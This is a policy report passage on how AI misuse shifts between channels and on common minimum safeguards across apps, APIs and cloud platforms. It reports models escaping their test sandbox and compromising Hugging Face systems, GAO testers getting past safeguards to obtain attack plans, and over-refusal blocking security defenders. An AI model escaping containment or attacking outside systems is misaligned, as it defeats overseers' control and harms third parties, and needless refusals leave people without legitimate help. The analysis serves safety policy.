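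Gas accounted for just over 40 percent of the deaths in 1963, about 2,350, and for almost none by 1975. Total deaths fell by 2,021, so deaths by other means rose by only about 330. If all of that rise came from people switching methods, about one in seven switched. Other things also changed over those 12 years, and later research found more switching among younger men. But the total would have fallen much less if most people had switched.

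### What carries over to software

The gas case shows that people who seem to have a settled purpose often don't look for a substitute when the easiest means disappears. This probably applies to many of the people who used Grok in early January. They were joining a craze on a site they already had open, and they could make an image by typing one short reply. Part of the attraction was that others would see the image, so a website that makes images privately offers less to someone who wanted an audience.

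The one-in-seven figure can't be applied to Grok. The alternatives to gas were harder to get, more frightening or less certain to work, while the alternative to Grok on X was the same Grok, available free at another web address. A burglar who moves to another town has to travel there and learn which houses are empty, but a Grok user could switch in a few seconds. Many people learned about the gap from news coverage, although that coverage also put pressure on xAI to close it.

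"Nearby" is also harder to define for software, because the nearest substitute depends on the user. A researcher who studies locks on one street can check the streets around it. After a restriction on a model's app, a programmer might switch to the API, a student to another company's app, and someone else to a friend with a powerful computer. A study that checks only one of these substitutes could miss a lot of displacement to the others.

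The average displacement found in criminology studies probably underestimates how much determined misusers would move to another channel, because they can spread the effort of switching over many requests. For casual misusers, the average may be about right or even too high. No study has yet measured the two groups separately for AI.

### Outside options in 2026

Even if a developer closed every gap between its own channels, misusers could still turn to other companies' models. In the Reuters test, reporters gave nearly identical prompts to the best-known rivals, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The easiest alternatives for making sexualised photos of real people were therefore specialist services and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

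Open-weight models are already good enough to make sexual fakes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of these fakes on an anonymous message board, describes how open image models, and later open video models, have made the problem worse.

Running an open model takes some skill and a suitable computer, but people who lack these can post a photo and a request on the message board, where a more skilled user makes the image for them. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board's request section, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that 86 percent asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and partners. An outside option can therefore be open to people who couldn't use the tool themselves, though they have to find the board and wait for an answer.

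Yet the Grok surge suggests that most people weren't using these options. One of the largest forums for sexual fakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. A video takes more work than an image, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. If everyone who used Grok this way had already had easy access to good substitutes, many more of these images should have existed before. Ease of use seems to have created most of the misuse, which implies that making such images harder to produce would prevent a lot of it. Some users will have come to like making them, though, and may now go to more trouble than they would have before.

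How well an open-weight model substitutes for a leading one in text and code depends on the task. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say the gap is closing. The lag matters much more for a difficult cyberattack than for abusive messages, as it does with the older models that customers can fine-tune.

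The lag also puts a time limit on what safeguards can prevent. Suppose open models take six months to match the leading model at a particular skill. Restricting that skill on every channel of the leading model then denies it to most misusers for those six months. After that, the restriction mainly affects misusers who can't or won't use an open model. Six months may be enough for defenders to fix the flaws the leading model can find, but the delay helps less against a harm with no fix, such as fake nudes.

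Developers sometimes defend their safeguards by pointing to what misusers could do with other models. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Supporting this kind of argument requires testing the same task on the other model, because a general ranking of models is little evidence about one kind of misuse. It also requires some evidence that misusers would actually use the other model, not only that it could do the task.

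### Is the app well protected?

People who worry about weakest-channel arbitrage usually assume that the app has strong safeguards. If misusers can get what they want from the app, they have little reason to switch to another channel, so differences between channels matter less.

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It randomly assigned each platform a scenario, either a mass-casualty attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four applied safeguards, such as refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a usable plan in less than 12 hours. Investigators checked the information with experts, their own research and surveillance.

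GAO didn't compare channels, so its results don't directly show whether an app is safer than an API. But they put a limit on how much a skilled misuser would gain by switching. Someone who can get a plan from a mainstream platform in 12 hours won't spend a week looking for an easier channel. In terms of the earlier worked example, the strong channel may not have been much harder than the weak one for people with the investigators' skills, at least in the spring of 2026.

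The investigators were professionals, so the result may not apply to beginners, who might have given up after the first refusals or a suspended account. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform and didn't reveal which platform produced which plan. One success can't show whether the same approach works nearly every time or one time in 20. The tests were also about seven months old when GAO released the report to the public on 18 November, and the four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

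A user who gets past a safeguard can still be noticed. A suspended account leaves a record, and a developer that sees repeated attempts to plan an attack can tell the police. The risk of detection may be a better reason to leave the app than its refusals are. Someone worried about detection would look for a channel that has weak identity checks or keeps records only briefly, even if its model refused just as often.

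### Data that would measure displacement

The developer has most of the information that was missing in the Grok case. No single record would be enough, because each covers a different part of the question.

| Data | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Daily counts of one kind of misuse on every channel, starting weeks before the restriction | The developer and its cloud partners | Whether misuse rose elsewhere as it fell on the restricted channel |
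| Accounts linked across channels | The developer, and operators that use safety identifiers | Whether the same people moved |
| The same counts for users who kept their access | A developer that restricts some users first | What would have happened without the restriction |
| Requests, visits and prices at outside services | Independent researchers | Whether people left the developer's channels altogether |
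| Reports from victims | Police, helplines and social networks | Whether harm fell, and not just the number of requests |

The counts have to use the same definition on every channel. Conger and colleagues classed at least 41 percent of the Grok account's images as sexualised, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and found 65 percent over nearly the same days. A developer that used the first definition for X and the second for the website would find a difference between the two even if there were none.

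For about five days after X's first restriction, subscribers kept access that other users had lost, which makes them a useful comparison group. Suppose each group had been making 10,000 sexualised images a day on X and 2,000 on the website. After the restriction, free users make none on X and 5,000 on the website. Subscribers make 8,000 on X, as the craze fades, and 2,500 on the website.

The subscribers' figures provide an estimate of what free users would have done without the limit. By that estimate, the limit removed 8,000 images a day from X and added 2,500 on the website (5,000 − 2,500), so about 31 percent of the misuse moved. Total harm would fall unless an image on the website did more than 3.2 times as much harm as one on X (8,000 ÷ 2,500).

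These numbers are invented, and the real comparison would have problems. Subscribers may be more committed users than people who don't pay, and five days is a short period. X's location block allows a second comparison, between countries with the block and similar countries without it. If both comparisons gave about the same answer, the evidence would be fairly convincing.

Linking accounts across channels also means monitoring users more closely, and most of them have done nothing wrong. A developer could reduce the intrusion by having an automated system match the accounts and report only totals, such as the share of restricted users who made similar requests through another channel within 30 days. Outside researchers could check the method without seeing anyone's name or images.

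Some of the records for Grok may still exist. X and xAI belonged to the same business, so one owner had the figures for both the restricted channel and the open ones. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to AI Forensics.

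## Minimum safeguards across all channels

When X restricted Grok's public account in January 2026, the same model stayed available with fewer limits on a separate website. A common minimum, one of three ways to design safeguards for a model with several channels, sets a level of protection that every channel must meet. It would have required the company to deal with the account and the website at the same time.

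### Three designs

The simplest design puts identical safeguards on every channel. Nobody gains by switching channels, and outsiders can compare channels to check that the safeguards match. But the same safeguard can affect channels differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the company's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action and continue, whereas in the API the task stops. Identical safeguards also can't be tailored to different audiences, such as children and security professionals.

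With a common minimum, the developer sets a baseline of safeguards for every channel and adds protection where the audience needs it. OpenAI partly does this. It monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in all external use that involves tools, which requires significant computing power, and it sets stricter limits for users under 18.

The third design applies strict safeguards by default and lifts them only for verified users. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to use the same standard safeguards for its consumer app and its API, and to adjust them only for vetted partners. The plan was not binding, and it listed consistency across platforms as a subject for further research. It is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

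A minimum standard for all channels can allow verified exceptions if it sets a level of protection instead of requiring a particular safeguard. For example, requiring every channel to refuse to write exploits would rule out Daybreak Red, but requiring every channel to keep the expected harm from exploits below some level would allow it if identity checks, account security and monitoring make up for the missing refusals.

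The earlier example of 100 potential misusers shows when a minimum is worth having. The difficulty of misuse was 20 points on the app and 30 on the API. Suppose the developer can add 60 points of protection in total. If it adds them all to the app, the difficulties become 80 and 30, and 70 people misuse the API. If it raises both channels to 55, only 45 people misuse the model.

That comparison assumes everyone can switch channels. If only half can, both plans leave 45 misusers, and if fewer than half can, protecting the app leaves fewer. The case for the minimum is stronger if misuse through the API does more harm than misuse through the app, and the case for protecting the app is stronger if protection is cheaper to add there.

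Once misusing the model is harder than using an alternative outside it, further safeguards prevent no additional harm. The minimum should therefore be high for harms where misusers have no good substitute for the model, and it can be lower where they have one.

### What belongs in the minimum

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is a starting point for setting minimum safeguards. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet these criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't.

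Minimum safeguards should also cover sexual images of real people made without their consent. A test based only on severity would leave these out because they don't kill thousands of people. But no audience has a legitimate need for them, so there is no reason for the protection to vary by channel.

| Protection against | In the minimum? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Yes | One success could be catastrophic |
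| Serious cyberattacks | Yes, with exceptions for verified defenders | Severe, but defenders need some of the same help |
| Sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | Yes | No audience has a legitimate need |
| Finding flaws in a customer's own code | Varies | Mostly useful to defenders |
| Adult fiction, strong language, drawings of cartoon characters | Varies | Depends on the audience and the product |
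| Emotional reliance and long sessions | Varies | Matters most for children and vulnerable adults |

Cyberattacks are the hardest case. In one test on recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more, and it declined 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent got through, so each channel also needs safeguards beyond refusal training.

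The minimum safeguards also have to include someone who can act on alerts. Even a classifier that works well adds little protection if the operator has nobody to read its alerts.

### How to find a weak channel

The earlier comparisons of apps and APIs often couldn't show whether a difference came from the channel, the model, the account or chance. A developer can avoid most of these problems by sending the same requests to the same version of the model on every channel, on the same day, from new accounts, and repeating each request. It should include harmless requests on the same subjects, since a channel that blocks everything would otherwise look safest.

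Monitoring and bans also differ between channels, so testing the model's answers isn't enough. OpenAI's listed measures for judging its safeguards include how many accounts testers can create without detection and how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. Both could differ between channels. On a cloud platform, the developer could agree with the host to send test traffic that imitates an attack, then check whether the host notices, who gets told, and whether the tester can start again elsewhere with a clean record.

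The most informative test would let skilled testers choose their own channel and switch whenever they liked. The time they needed to get a useful answer, plus a penalty for each ban, would directly measure how hard the easiest route is. The test would also reveal combinations that testing each channel separately would miss, such as planning an attack in the app and carrying it out through the API.

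Showing that a channel is strong takes many attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. Doing this for three types of harm on each of five channels takes 4,500 attempts. With small samples, chance can make a channel look weak. If five channels each have a true success rate of 5 percent and testers make 60 attempts on each, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will have a measured success rate of 10 percent or more. Testers should therefore retest the channel with the worst result before acting on that result.

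The table gives invented results for one model, assuming that 1,000 people want its help with each type of harm. Each percentage is the share who succeed on a channel before someone stops them. The number in brackets is how many would succeed if everyone able to reach that channel tried it.

| Channel | People who can reach it | Biological weapons | Serious cyberattacks | Sexual images of real people |
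|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 1,000 | 0.1% (1) | 1% (10) | 2% (20) |
| API | 400 | 0.1% (0.4) | 1% (4) | 4% (16) |
| Cloud platform with a faulty biology classifier | 100 | 3% (3) | 1% (1) | 4% (4) |
| Operator's image editor | 500 | 0.1% (0.5) | 1% (5) | 40% (200) |
| Vetted cybersecurity version | 2 | 0.1% (0.002) | 90% (1.8) | 4% (0.08) |

The average success rate for biological weapons is about 0.7 percent, but misusers don't spread evenly across the channels. If the 100 people who can reach the cloud platform all use it, three succeed. About one of the other 900 succeeds through another channel. Repairing the classifier would cut total successes from about four to about one, even though only a tenth of the misusers can reach that platform.

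Looking only at the highest success rate can also mislead. The vetted version has by far the highest rate for cyberattacks, but with two misusers it produces 1.8 successes, compared with ten on the app. The vetted version is the bigger problem only if each of its successes does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as one on the app. In the earlier example of vetted access, that ratio was ten to one.

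The same weighting helps compare different harms. The image editor produces 200 successes and the faulty cloud platform three. If helping with a biological weapon did 1,000 times as much expected harm as one image, the cloud platform would matter more even if only a tenth as many people wanted that help. A release decision should start from the worst of these weighted results. The developer needn't delay the whole model, because it can hold back the cloud platform and release the model elsewhere. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend such changes to release conditions.

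### What the frameworks and laws require

The three largest American developers' frameworks and the two best-known laws and codes do not set a level of protection for each channel, but some of their rules apply to weak channels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic commits to using classifiers to prevent people with basic technical training from making chemical or biological weapons. These classifiers must be at least as robust as its first ones for this purpose, with exemptions for trusted users. The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its "product surfaces" won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. One weak channel could defeat that argument, but the policy doesn't list the channels or require a test of each. It requires an Anthropic officer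 to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and this review might catch a weak cloud platform before launch. The policy's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks by users, although Anthropic's classifiers cover them in practice.

Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate research, developers account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products. An incident in July 2026 shows why these tools matter. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes this as the models' own misaligned behaviour, since nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. But the same safeguards would also have been missing if an employee or intruder had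 tried to misuse such a model.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to a rule about channels. The company must review its safeguards again when a model's deployment conditions change significantly, for example when it enables fine-tuning. Before releasing a highly capable model, it must also address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm in at least one of three ways:

- Users can't get the harmful help.
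- Monitoring stops them before they do too much damage.
- The people with access can be trusted.

A poorly guarded API is presumably such a vector, and OpenAI could protect it differently from ChatGPT. The framework doesn't specify whether adding a cloud platform counts as a significant change, or how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly argues that sections on safeguards aren't much of a commitment if they state no level of assurance. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

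The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a company body to approve a safety case (an argument that the risk is acceptable) before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The framework doesn't set separate levels for the Gemini app, the API and Google Cloud.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those who sign promise safety measures suited to the model's "release and distribution strategy". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and with California's SB 53, uses the same phrase. Under this wording, developers have reason to consider their channels, but they can decide how much safeguards may differ between them.

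SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each developer chooses its own safeguards, but California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a common minimum for all channels would become legally enforceable if a developer wrote it into its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both the California and EU rules, which may help explain why the law doesn't require a common minimum either.

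OpenAI has since proposed that governments place security duties on the services that host models and the businesses that build on them, as well as on developers and users. These duties would apply to cloud platforms and operators, which a developer's own framework can bind only by contract.

### What a common minimum costs

Strict minimum safeguards block legitimate work on every channel. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will stop some businesses and government agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The extra checks can also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

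Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this drawback the "safety penalty". A model may refuse a security team's request to explain a malicious program because the request looks like an attacker's. Talos's main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Few other companies could have switched so quickly. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback model under their own control.

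The complaint is strongest for emergencies. Verified access can remove the refusals, but a company that applies on the day of an attack may be approved too late. Developers could reduce this risk by approving defenders in advance and speeding up approval for companies already under attack. Talos also claims that attackers face no penalty at all, which is an overstatement because open models have the drawbacks described earlier.

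Minimum safeguards take a larger share of revenue from small operators because many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the business. Suppose meeting the minimum costs an operator $20,000 a year in identity checks, software changes and staff time. That is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up that earns $200,000 and 0.02 percent for a company that earns $100 million. A large operator can also negotiate its own arrangement with the developer. If small operators leave the market or buy access from an unauthorised reseller, the minimum could weaken the protection it was meant to provide. Developers could avoid some of these problems by running the checks themselves and giving operators a simple way to attach safety identifiers.

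How much privacy customers lose depends on how the developer writes the minimum safeguard. Requiring the developer to hold every customer's text for 30 days would revive the retention dispute of 2026. The rule could instead require that someone detect patterns across requests, which would allow the customer to control the storage.

### Is a minimum worth having?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends mostly on how people use a model. For example, a phishing email can contain the same words as honest marketing, and the harm lies in the link or attachment, which the model may never see. Training the model to refuse would block honest businesses, so Narayanan and Kapoor think defences such as email filters are often better placed to stop the harm.

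This is a good argument against a long list of forbidden subjects in every channel. It is a weaker argument against forbidding detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because few people have an innocent reason to ask and developers can't rely on a later filter to stop the harm. The argument also supports testing each channel separately. If safety isn't a property of the weights, a developer can't show that a cloud platform is safe by testing the same weights in its own app.

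The security engineer Rescorla (2026) makes a more direct challenge in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, arguing that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. He says safeguards on company-hosted models are "modestly effective", but that attackers keep finding ways around them and that skilled users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model without making it much less capable. He would therefore put more effort into limiting the damage from misuse.

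Developers reply that safeguards don't have to stop everyone. Under OpenAI's framework, monitoring can be enough if it catches misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and Anthropic asks that safeguards be hard to get around reliably and for long. OpenAI also argues that defenders now have a temporary advantage, so a delay gives them time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Rescorla's own account gives this reply some support, since he thinks safeguards can at best force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind those of the leading models.

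The value of a common minimum depends on who does the harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 misusers are sophisticated, and the minimum stops none of them but 80 percent of the others. If a sophisticated misuser does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, total harm falls by 73 percent. If a sophisticated misuser does 1,000 times as much, it falls by only 7 percent. The 73 percent figure is likely to be closer for fake sexual images, where ordinary users probably do most of the harm. The 7 percent figure may be closer for attacks on critical systems, where a minimum is useful mainly for the delay it causes.

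The availability of less protected rival models also puts pressure on developers to lower their minimum safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 partly because it feared that if only careful developers paused to add protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.
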